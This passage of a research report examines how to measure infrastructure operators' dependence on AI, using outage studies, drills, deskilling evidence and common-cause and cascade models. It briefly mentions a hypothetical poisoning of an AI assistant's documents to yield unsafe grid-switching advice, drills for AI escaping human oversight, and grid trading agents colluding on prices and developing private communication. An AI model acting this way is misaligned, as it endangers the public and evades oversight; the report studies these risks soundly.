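| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern | Similar failures recur at different plants |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm | One failure interrupts many plants and people fall ill |
| 5 | Controls compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale | Staff can no longer restore service without the AI |

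A scale like this gives engineers and ministers a shared vocabulary and lets officials agree in advance how to respond to each level. Its weakness as a measure of dependence is that levels 2 and above mostly apply only after something has gone wrong. If AI took over dosing at every plant in a country, the software worked well and nobody held drills, the rating would stay at 0 for lack of evidence. A regulator could avoid this by treating the absence of a recent drill as a warning.

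### Arbitrary weights

A weighted average of the indicator scores gives officials and journalists the single number they like, but the result can depend entirely on the weights. In this invented example, each score runs from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous).

| | Criticality | Concentration | Difficulty of switching | Autonomy | Missing fallback | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on fallback |
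|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 58 | 40 |
| Utility B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 65 |

Utility A looks more dangerous with equal weights, but Utility B looks far more dangerous if fallback counts for half of the total. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to set such weights, particularly where data on past shocks are sparse.

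An average also lets a good score on one indicator offset a bad score on another, which is often wrong for infrastructure. If people can take over everything the AI does for as long as necessary, it hardly matters that the AI is critical and hard to replace. But a moderate score for autonomy does little to offset people being unable to take over any of the AI's work. The formula for service lost multiplies its terms, so it reflects this better than an average does.

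Defenders of indicators can reply that the indicators don't need to be combined into a total. Gandhi and colleagues published Australia's results as a profile, and they want affected communities to help decide which risks should take priority. If a government insists on a ranking, analysts can recalculate it with many sets of weights and report only the differences that persist. The ranking of Utilities A and B would change with the weights, and a regulator would learn more from the 90 in Utility B's row than from either average.

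### Scores that operators can game

Once an indicator affects an operator's reputation or costs, the operator has a reason to improve its score in the easiest way. A utility could replace one vendor with three that all resell the same model. It could have a clerk click "approve" on every recommendation, so that the AI's measured autonomy fell to zero. It could schedule its drills for days with mild weather. A company assessed by the method of Simons and colleagues could raise its coverage by publishing more documents.

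The Board's advice to consider several indicators together helps against some of this gaming. Buying the same model through several resellers would lower concentration among vendors but not among models, and rapid approvals would show up in the time spent on each decision. Inspectors could also choose the date of a drill. Some gaming would be welcome, since a company that trained more staff in manual dosing just to improve its score would still have more staff who could do it. Public documents are the easiest evidence to game, so they should carry the least weight.

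### How much is too much?

No authority has established what level of concentration is dangerous for AI in a water sector, or how much fallback is enough. Competition authorities' cut-offs for mergers are of little help because they concern power over prices. Gandhi and colleagues had the same problem in Australia, with neither a defined ideal nor comparable results from other countries. They could report 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But an average shows only what is usual, so it would also be too low if every country had too few beds for a biological attack.

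The Institute defines its levels with words such as "isolated" and "widespread", which two officials could apply differently to the same ten incidents, so the levels are not precise thresholds.

An indicator can be useful without a threshold if its direction is clear. A regulator doesn't need to know the safe level of the index to be concerned when its value for the model layer rises from 3,000 to 6,800 in two years. Some thresholds also follow from the service itself. If an operator needs 26 weeks to replace its AI and can manage for only three without it, the arrangement is inadequate regardless of what other operators do. The same is true if the tanks hold eight hours of water and staff need twelve hours to restore safe dosing.

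### No test against real failures

The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that operators with worse scores suffer worse failures. Simons and colleagues leave this for future work, along with the more basic check of whether two people coding the same documents would reach the same results. That check could matter, because another coder might have counted Microsoft's documents as covering rapid intervention. Simons and colleagues write that the documents did not discuss it, but under that heading their own table of evidence lists software that detects and stops risky agent actions.

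Serious failures are also too rare to test the risk scores quickly. Suppose 50 utilities with high scores each had a 2% chance of a serious AI failure per year, and 50 with low scores each had a 1% chance. Over ten years, one would expect ten failures in the first group and five in the second. But if the scores had no predictive value, at least ten of 15 failures would still fall in the high-score group about 15% of the time by chance. A decade of data would therefore not settle whether the scores predict failures, even if they correctly identified a doubled risk.

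Gandhi and colleagues answer that their approach is meant for cases where governments must plan with little data on past shocks. They call its results a preliminary input to a wider assessment. This is a fair defence of using indicators to set priorities, such as which ten utilities to inspect first. It would not justify fining a utility for its score or telling the public that a sector is safe.

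Structural indicators may also be easier to test than the objection suggests, because most of them are meant to predict how much service people lose when an AI system fails, not how often it fails. Researchers can therefore test them on small failures as well as disasters. When a shared model goes down for an hour, they can compare the service lost at operators that scored well on fallback with the service lost at operators that scored badly. If the losses are the same, the indicator is not measuring fallback.

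## What outages, exercises and experiments show

When an AI service stops, its users find out how much of their work they can do without it. Such interruptions are common. The Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's Claude API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Wu's *AIDA* (2026), an archive of AI outages, counts 709 disruptions of 1 to 24 hours at 17 AI developers from January 2025 to October 2026.

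Each of these outages was a small test of dependence, but nobody chose the conditions. Outages also reveal only what happens when AI stops, so researchers need other experiments to find out what people do when it gives bad advice.

### Trading while ChatGPT was down

An event study compares a measurement during an event with its normal value. Suppose investors usually trade 50 million of a group of companies' shares between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., but only 46 million, or 8% less, on a day when an AI model is down. One such fall could be chance, so researchers average over several outages. The method works well for outages because traders don't choose when they happen, and a quiet market is unlikely to cause one.

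Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used this approach in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, the team found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. The team also checked news reports for other services that had failed at the same times.

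Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average according to Chong, and by roughly 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, a later article from the same university. Even a 6% fall is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old.

The details support the idea that losing ChatGPT caused the fall in trading volume. Volume fell only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with more short-term institutional investors. Prices also moved less in response to trades, as one would expect if fewer well-informed people were trading.

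Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found a similar effect among small investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. A placebo test, which checks whether the method produces an effect where none should exist, found no significant effect.

The studies are good evidence that AI affected people's decisions, but much weaker evidence that anyone needed it. The exchanges kept running and anyone who wanted to trade could do so, so neither result means that the stock market lost 5% or 10% of its service. Some investors may have waited to trade. Cheng and colleagues also could not observe how investors used ChatGPT.

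Regulators can also withdraw AI, as Italy did when it banned ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italians used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because news about a company would have affected both groups.

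### When the substitutes fail too

Cheng told Lee that fears of a market shutdown caused by one AI tool's failure are "unwarranted because competing tools are available". Large financial firms usually have several such tools. The argument is reasonable if the tools fail at different times.

Outages at three AI companies overlapped on 3 September 2026. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, problems with Claude and Grok began within minutes of each other shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern Time. OpenAI reported trouble at 10:43, and all three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m. A firm that moved its work from Claude to ChatGPT that morning could have lost access to both.

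Anthropic blamed its outage on an infrastructure problem and OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to affected "compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that no common cause has been publicly confirmed. Even without one, users switching from a failed service could in principle overload another.

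An operator can't rule out a shared weakness by reading its suppliers' status pages. Wu found that 95% of status reports omitted the root cause. Among the longer AI disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider further up the supply chain.

### Needing AI to build a system or to run it

Wu also used the archive to distinguish organisations that depend on AI to write their software from those that depend on it while the software runs. The study covered trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of a new program and every trade the program later makes.

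On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was still at 66% two days later, and then appeared to recover. Over four days, releases were down by about 15%, with an interval from almost no change to a 31% fall.

Bots already in operation kept trading, and the rate of arbitrage (trades that profit from price differences) across all AI outages was 0.99 of normal. The same people's releases of unrelated programs did not fall either, so a general problem with the internet or the blockchain is an unlikely explanation. Wu points out that a winning bot has to act within milliseconds, whereas a request to a cloud language model can take several seconds.

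A utility could have the same pattern. If its engineers use AI to write forecasting software, a day without the AI would delay the next version of the software but would not affect that night's forecast. By contrast, the agents that screen outage requests at CAISO work on the next day's schedule, so staff would notice the same night if they failed.

The difference shrinks as an outage gets longer. Trading bots need frequent revision to stay competitive, and control software needs security fixes. A system that runs for months without AI may still depend on AI for a repair the following year.

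### CrowdStrike and the cloud failures of 2025

The best-measured common-cause failures in infrastructure were not AI failures, but they are useful evidence because a faulty update to a shared AI model could reach operators in much the same way.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to computers running Windows. The machines crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. The update hit 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). It still caused thousands of flight cancellations and disrupted banks, ports and emergency services. A failure that hits a small share of machines can evidently do a great deal of damage if they belong to large organisations that other people need.

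In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals. A system they had built to detect ransomware attacks was already running that day. It checked every few hours whether hospitals' internet-connected services responded.

Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption. The team examined 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including access to health records, scans and fetal monitors. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Among hospitals whose recovery the team could time from address scans, about 58% were back within six hours and about 8% took more than two days.

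Some of those 759 hospitals might have had trouble on any day. But the team also tested the connections through which hospitals share electronic records, and failures there rose far beyond ordinary variation, from an average of six a day in the two weeks before the update to 128 on the day itself.

Tully and colleagues could see that a service had stopped responding, but not whether nurses had switched to paper and treated everyone on time, so their figures measure exposure, which is only part of dependence. The data covered hospitals that use one supplier's record software, and services in the cloud or behind firewalls were harder to see. Even so, this is better evidence than any authority had, as the team knew of no public or private body that could monitor the availability of the country's hospital technology in near real time.

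For cloud failures too, a list of the organisations affected does not measure their losses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes an outage of about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. Errors in a database service lasted less than three hours, but connection problems elsewhere in the region continued into the afternoon. An operator that expected everything to recover with the database would have underestimated the outage by most of a working day.

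Trade Magazin's *Global internet outage paralyzes digital services* reports that customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, three brands of one British banking group, could not log in to mobile banking, and that card payments failed in many places. About a week later, a configuration error at Microsoft's Azure cloud caused an eight-hour outage that affected Alaska Airlines and the websites of Heathrow airport and NatWest, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. These accounts show that unrelated services can fail together. They don't give the share of payments that failed or flights that left late, so readers can't calculate from them how much service was lost.

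### AI failures that reached a public service

Few documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show an AI failure interrupting an infrastructure operator's service. The clearest come from transport.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The only official explanation, reported in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), is a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the driving model, the network or something else. Whatever the cause, the cars had no fallback that could clear the road, and police and company staff had to help.

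The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 is more informative because the AI mostly worked. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The blackout also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some cars on already congested streets.

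A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, staff receive about 17 requests a minute, and a team that can answer 20 a minute keeps up. If every car starts asking once every ten minutes, the team receives 100 requests a minute and the queue grows by 80 a minute. The team is an adequate fallback when individual cars need help, but not when the whole fleet has the same problem at once.

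The evidence from other outages is weaker. The newsletter Outage Roundup (2026) mentions reports that an AI agent caused an Amazon cloud outage in December 2025, but Amazon disputes this. Reports of the overlapping outages in September 2026 describe trouble with chatbots and coding tools, not with electricity or water.

The short list is mildly reassuring. It fits the evidence that most operators use AI for office work or keep people who can take over. But it would also be short if operators did not disclose such events or recorded them as ordinary equipment faults.

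### Do people lose the skill?

People who stop doing a task may get worse at it. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

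This study was observational, so it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall in detection. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, and three months is a surprisingly short time for experienced specialists' detection rate to fall by a fifth. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial in which some centres get the AI later than others.

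Wu cites a contrasting study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. People who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. A support agent reads the assistant's suggestion and can reuse its wording later, while a marker on a screen shows a doctor where to look but not how to search.

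Researchers have studied the problem for longer in aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots mostly still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

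If control rooms are similar, a dispatcher who has always worked with AI for the past two years will still know how to open a breaker but may have more trouble deciding which one to open. A drill that only tests whether staff remember how to operate the controls would not detect that problem.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of it on a power grid. Someone tampers with the documents that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Laboratory experiments have produced the behaviour this scenario relies on.

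Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simplified flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, most students followed it.

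People can miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

Both studies used volunteers on simplified tasks with older automation. A professional dispatcher has more training and far more to lose, but also works long shifts in which nothing goes wrong. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how often errors would be missed in a real control room. But many plans for human oversight depend on a person looking at a correct gauge in front of them, and the experiments show that it is unsafe to assume they will.

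### Switching the AI off on purpose

A degraded-mode exercise runs a service without one of its normal parts. It avoids the main weaknesses of accidental outages, because the operator chooses the duration and prepares the measurements. For a water plant that uses AI to set chemical doses, it could work like this:

1. The operator sets limits for safe water and a rule for stopping the test, such as any reading near the minimum chlorine level.
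2. It records output, water quality and staffing over several comparable shifts with the AI on.
3. It cuts staff off from the AI without telling the shift crew the exact time. The models can keep calculating where the crew can't see them, which allows a later comparison and a quick return if something goes wrong.
4. The crew runs the plant with laboratory tests and dosing tables, while observers record safe output, errors, overtime and the time taken to reach a steady level.
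5. The operator reconnects the AI and records how long normal service takes to return, including any time spent correcting the data that the models missed.

Suppose the plant normally produces 10 million litres an hour, and the test lasts 12 hours.

| Part of the test | Normal output (million litres) | Safe output without AI (million litres) | Shortfall (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour, while staff set up manual dosing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
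| Next 11 hours | 110 | 99 | 11 |
| Whole test | 120 | 103 | 17 |

The plant lost about 14% of its output (17 ÷ 120). It took an hour to reach a steady 90% and never got back to 100%. If the storage tanks started with 20 million litres, they would have covered the whole shortfall, so customers would have noticed nothing and the plant would have appeared to pass the test. But the tanks would have only 3 million litres left. With output still short by 1 million litres an hour, the town would start to run short of water three hours after the test ended.

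Most drills are short, but operators may have to rely on backup procedures for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint on CrowdStrike and health care, reports that hospitals forced onto backup procedures by a cyber-attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. A drill that lasts one shift can't reproduce the exhaustion staff may feel in the third week. The operator could separately check whether it has enough trained people to fill a three-week rota.

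Operators have good reasons to hesitate. They can't stop supplying water for an experiment, and a test that made people ill would do more harm than not knowing the result. They could begin with a simulator, move to one treatment line while the others run normally, and test the whole plant only when demand is low and the tanks are full. These precautions make the test safer but less like an emergency.

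Some sectors already run similar exercises. Hospitals hold downtime drills, in which staff work without electronic records. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes how clinicians at one large US hospital group write patient information on paper during downtime.

Electricity comes closest to having a legal requirement to practise working without AI. A North American reliability standard, EOP-008, requires the organisations that control the grid to test their plan for losing their main control centre every year. They have to record how long the move to backup takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. The standard was not written with AI in mind, and the backup centre may run the same forecasting and dispatch models as the main one, so an operator could pass every year and never work without its AI. Adding a session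 with those models disconnected would be a modest change to the existing test.

No infrastructure sector appears to require a test in which only the AI is switched off, and no operator appears to have published the loss and recovery time from one. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular exercises for AI developers, but these would rehearse raising the alarm about an AI that escapes human oversight and would not show whether, for example, a water company could dose chemicals by hand.

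### What incident databases can count

AI incident databases collect reports of harm or malfunction, mostly from the news, and are useful for finding cases. For example, the OECD's monitor lists the Wuhan stoppage in *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), which gives the number of vehicles and records that there were no injuries.

The same monitor lists many chatbot outages, but a total would be hard to interpret. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) describes an outage with just over 250 complaints as a disruption to "critical digital workflows". Its entry for a Claude outage later that month, *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), cites more than 2,000 reports but emphasizes that the effects were limited. An AI-generated summary of a third outage, *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services*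 (2026), refers to "growing dependence on AI assistants for critical tasks". The entry reports no measurement of dependence, so counting such phrases would measure the style of the summaries.

Duplicate reports are another problem. Wu reduced 8,189 reports about AI and related services to 5,868 distinct incidents. One Chinese developer had opened 35 tickets for a single outage, one an hour.

Public outage reports capture only the problems that people notice. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes data from Downdetector, a site where people report problems, in which days of heavy disruption to AI platforms rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. This is strong evidence that more people noticed outages, but a model that failed overnight inside a water company would prompt hardly any reports if the water supply continued.

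Outage counts also don't measure consequences. Outage Roundup counted 388 outages for Anthropic and 31 for Microsoft Azure in the 12 months to February 2026, including minor ones. That period covers the eight-hour Azure failure that affected an airline, an airport and a bank. The counts don't show which operators were using each service during an outage or what they could still do without it.

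## Models of how AI failures could spread

There is no public record of one AI fault disabling ten grid operators at once, so analysts have to use models to estimate how likely that is and how much service people would lose. Engineers, economists and physicists developed the main models for nuclear plants, whole economies and power networks. The arithmetic works for AI with little change, but most of the inputs are missing.

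### One fault, ten operators

Nuclear engineers install spare pumps and generators so a plant can survive the failure of any one of them. Spares help little if a single cause disables them all, so reliability engineers have standard ways to estimate how often that happens.

Suppose ten grid operators each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to need planning for.

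The beta-factor model splits each operator's failure probability, Q, into a part that affects only that operator and a part that comes from a cause they all share:

*Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ*

If β is 0.1, each operator has a 0.9% chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.1% chance that all ten fail together. The probability of total failure is now about 10⁻³, or one year in a thousand.

The average does not show this change, because the expected number of failures is about 0.1 a year (10 × 0.01) whether or not the operators' failures share a cause.

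| β | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.4% | 1 in 200 |

As β rises, failures cluster together, so fewer years have any failure. A regulator who judged these sectors by the number of years with a failure would rate the most dangerous sector as the safest.

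The beta-factor model is crude, since it allows a shared cause to hit either every operator or none. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, in its own risk models, though its handbook accepts that the beta factor can be useful when data are scarce. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events that hit a given number of components:

*αₖ = events in which exactly k components failed ÷ all failure events*

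Suppose three utilities use the same AI model. Of 100 recorded failure events, 95 hit one utility, three hit two and two hit all three, so α₃, the share of events that hit all three, is 0.02. The 100 events contain 107 individual failures (95 + 6 + 6), six of them from the events that hit all three. If each utility has a 1% chance of failure per year, the chance that all three fail together is about 1% × 6/107, or 1 in 1,800. If failures were independent, the chance would be one in a million.

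The 100 events would be hard to collect. With β at 0.1, the ten grid operators together would have a failure event about once every 11 years, and only about one event in 90 would affect all ten. Even after a century of perfect records, they could still be unable to estimate β.

Nuclear engineers pool data on common-cause failures from many plants over many years. The NRC counts 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, and Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes an update that used the most recent 15 years of reports. A pump design can stay in service that long, but an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year, so a 15-year record would mostly describe models it had already replaced.

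The nuclear figures offer a rough starting point. In a preliminary review, the NRC found that only about 10% of the common-cause events involved similar components in different reactor units. It therefore tells analysts to multiply its usual factors by 0.1 when they study failures across units. Separate operators resemble separate reactor units more than two pumps in one room, so a similar reduction might be reasonable for utilities that each trained their own forecasting model. The reduction would probably be too large for utilities that call the same cloud-hosted model, since the supplier can change that model for all of them at once.

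Analysts also have to decide which operators belong in the same group. The NRC groups components that have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because their packing failed. AI vendors that build on the same model would pose the same problem.

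Common-cause models estimate how many operators lose their AI, but not how much service customers lose. The loss of service depends on each operator's fallback and on what happens to the other sectors it supplies.

### Losses that pass between sectors

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted a method from economics to follow a loss from one sector to the next. The economist Wassily Leontief had used tables of what each industry buys from the others to predict how a change in one would affect the rest. Haimes and Jiang replaced sales with inoperability, the share of its normal function that a sector can't perform. Later work writes the model like this:

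*q = A\*q + c\**

Here q lists each sector's final loss, c\* lists the initial shocks, and A\* is a table of dependence coefficients. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) applies the method to linked power and water networks and defines a coefficient as the inoperability that one infrastructure's failure induces in another. A coefficient of 0.3 means that the second sector loses 30% of its function if the first fails completely.

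Suppose electricity depends on telecoms for remote control, with a coefficient of 0.4, and telecoms depend on electricity with a coefficient of 0.3. A shock removes 10% of the electricity supply.

*electricity loss = 0.4 × telecoms loss + 10%*

*telecoms loss = 0.3 × electricity loss*

Putting the second equation into the first gives an electricity loss of 10% ÷ (1 − 0.12), or about 11.4%. Telecoms lose 0.3 times that, or about 3.4%. Following the loss round by round gives the same answer. A 10% loss of electricity reduces telecoms by 3%, which reduces electricity by another 1.2%, which reduces telecoms by another 0.36%, and so on until the additions become negligible.

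AI can be added to this model with a dependence coefficient equal to the share of service that would disappear without it. In the earlier example, one utility would lose 6% of its service without AI and the other would lose 36%. In a complete AI failure, the country would lose about 6.8% of its electricity and 2% of its telecoms if every electricity company resembled the first utility, and about 41% and 12% if they all resembled the second. Operators could measure the coefficients directly in drills. The hypothetical water plant that produced 14% less during a 12-hour test without AI would have a coefficient of 0.14, at least for outages of that length.

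Analysts usually take the coefficients from economic accounts instead. Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling interdependencies of critical infrastructures after hurricane Sandy*, did this for the New York area, which the storm hit in 2012. They started with two US government tables, one showing which goods each industry makes and the other which goods it uses. They converted the entries to shares and multiplied the tables to get a national table of how much each industry takes from every other. They then scaled this table to New York and parts of New Jersey with regional economic data. To model recovery, they assumed that repairs go quickly at first and slow down later.

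When a shock hit one sector, the calculation gave "extremely low" losses in the others, so Cimellaro and colleagues treated the raw values as suitable only for ranking sectors and rescaled them to get more realistic percentages. The ranking still has some connection to the data, but the rescaled percentages do not measure what New York lost.

The values are probably low because they are based on spending. In the national table, about 7.5 cents of every dollar of inputs to utilities came from mining, a category that includes gas extraction. That figure is a fair measure of spending, but it understates how much utilities need gas, since a gas-fired power station can't produce electricity without it. The error would be worse for AI, because a utility might spend only a tenth of a cent of each dollar on an AI dispatch tool that it can't run without.

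The version that Cimellaro and colleagues used also starts from a fall in demand. If a power company fails, this kind of model mainly calculates how much less the company buys from its suppliers, whereas a hospital wants to know what happens to the company's customers. Oosterhaven (2022), in *Negative IO Supply Shock Analyses*, makes the stronger criticism that the inoperability model captures only part of the harm that works through demand and ignores substitution altogether, although a factory that loses one supplier often finds another. For AI, an analyst mainly needs to know whether users can switch suppliers or return to manual work.

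The model is also linear, so doubling the shock doubles the losses. With the coefficients above, a 90% shock to electricity would produce an impossible loss of 102%. Haimes and Jiang describe the linear version as a first approximation. It is most useful for small disruptions, and for finding which sector would pass on the most damage if the coefficients were right.

### Why a network can collapse suddenly

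A slightly larger shock can sometimes cause a far larger loss. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) illustrates this with power stations and the servers that control them. A failure at one station takes down servers, which shuts down more stations, until more than half of the system is blacked out.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified case. Two networks have the same number of nodes, which can stand for power stations and servers. Each station depends on one server, and that server depends on the same station. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

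1. A random share of the stations fails, and their partner servers fail with them.
2. Some of the surviving stations have lost their connection to the main cluster. They fail too, along with their servers.
3. The server network now has gaps in places unrelated to the damage among the stations. Servers cut off from their main cluster fail, and so do their stations.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes lose their connection.

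For large random networks in which each node has four links on average, the equations give these results:

| Share of nodes removed at the start | Working after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 51% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 43% | 39% | 36% | 0% |

In this example, five percentage points more initial damage makes the difference between keeping nearly half the nodes and losing all of them. The system collapses when the share of nodes that survive the initial damage falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node, which here is about 61%. Just above that threshold, 31% of all nodes still work at the end, and just below it, none do. A single network with initial damage at that threshold would keep about 54% of its nodes. It would shrink gradually as the damage increased and break up completely only after losing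 75% of its nodes.

Networks with fewer links can normally operate much closer to the threshold. With an average of 2.5 links per node, removing less than 2% of the nodes would be enough to destroy the system, although only about 62% of the nodes would work before any were removed.

Collapse is abrupt because each round of damage hits the other network at random and cuts off nodes that were previously safe. When the initial damage is small, each round does less harm than the last and the cascade dies out. In the 40% case, losses slow to about 1.4 percentage points a round before speeding up again, so an operator could easily conclude during the slowdown that the system was stabilising.

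Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs makes two interdependent networks more fragile, even though it makes random failures less damaging in a single network, where most failures miss the hubs. When networks are interdependent, a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

These results describe idealised networks, so 39% is not an estimate of the point at which a real grid would collapse. The model leaves out the physics of electricity, including how the failure of one line can overload another. It also counts every node outside the main cluster as failed, although a town cut off from the main grid may still have power if it has its own generator. In smaller networks the threshold is less sharp, so the same amount of damage may or may not destroy the system.

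Applying the model to AI would require further changes. Grid companies and data centres depend on each other, but one cloud region may serve dozens of operators, so the links are not one to one. The model would also need to account for manual fallback. If a station can run by hand for a day after its server fails, engineers have time to repair the server, which could stop the cascade in the first round. An analyst would need to know which stations can do this before drawing conclusions about an actual country.

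### Simulating AI agents on a grid

A simulation can include such details. The analyst gives every power line, storage tank, operator and AI agent its own rules, runs the system forward in small steps and repeats the run many times with different faults. This added realism requires numbers for each rule. If the analyst has to guess 50 of them, the output may look very precise but be little better than the guesses.

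Simulations are well suited to problems that arise when AI systems react to one another, even though none of them breaks down. For example, 200,000 home batteries that each charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts can together draw or supply 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. If the same trading model controls them all and a price rise makes it switch them from charging to discharging at the same moment, the grid has to absorb a swing of 2,000 megawatts. If five different models control equal shares and react several minutes apart, each swing is only 400 megawatts.

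Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore this sort of problem in a scenario about a smart grid, a power network in which software agents trade and manage electricity. Their scenario has four patterns:

- Trading agents follow one another and make prices volatile.
- Agents keep prices high without any explicit agreement to do so.
- Different kinds of agents produce chaotic market behaviour together.
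- Agents develop their own ways of communicating.

Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS describe their work as exploratory, and its purpose is to identify risks. A grid company could use the four patterns as a checklist, checking whether its market rules would stop each one. The work gives no basis for saying whether the chance of a blackout from herding is 1% or 10%.

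### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers reduces the risk of common-cause failure only if the suppliers' models fail in different situations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another, and 20 models' ratings of how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

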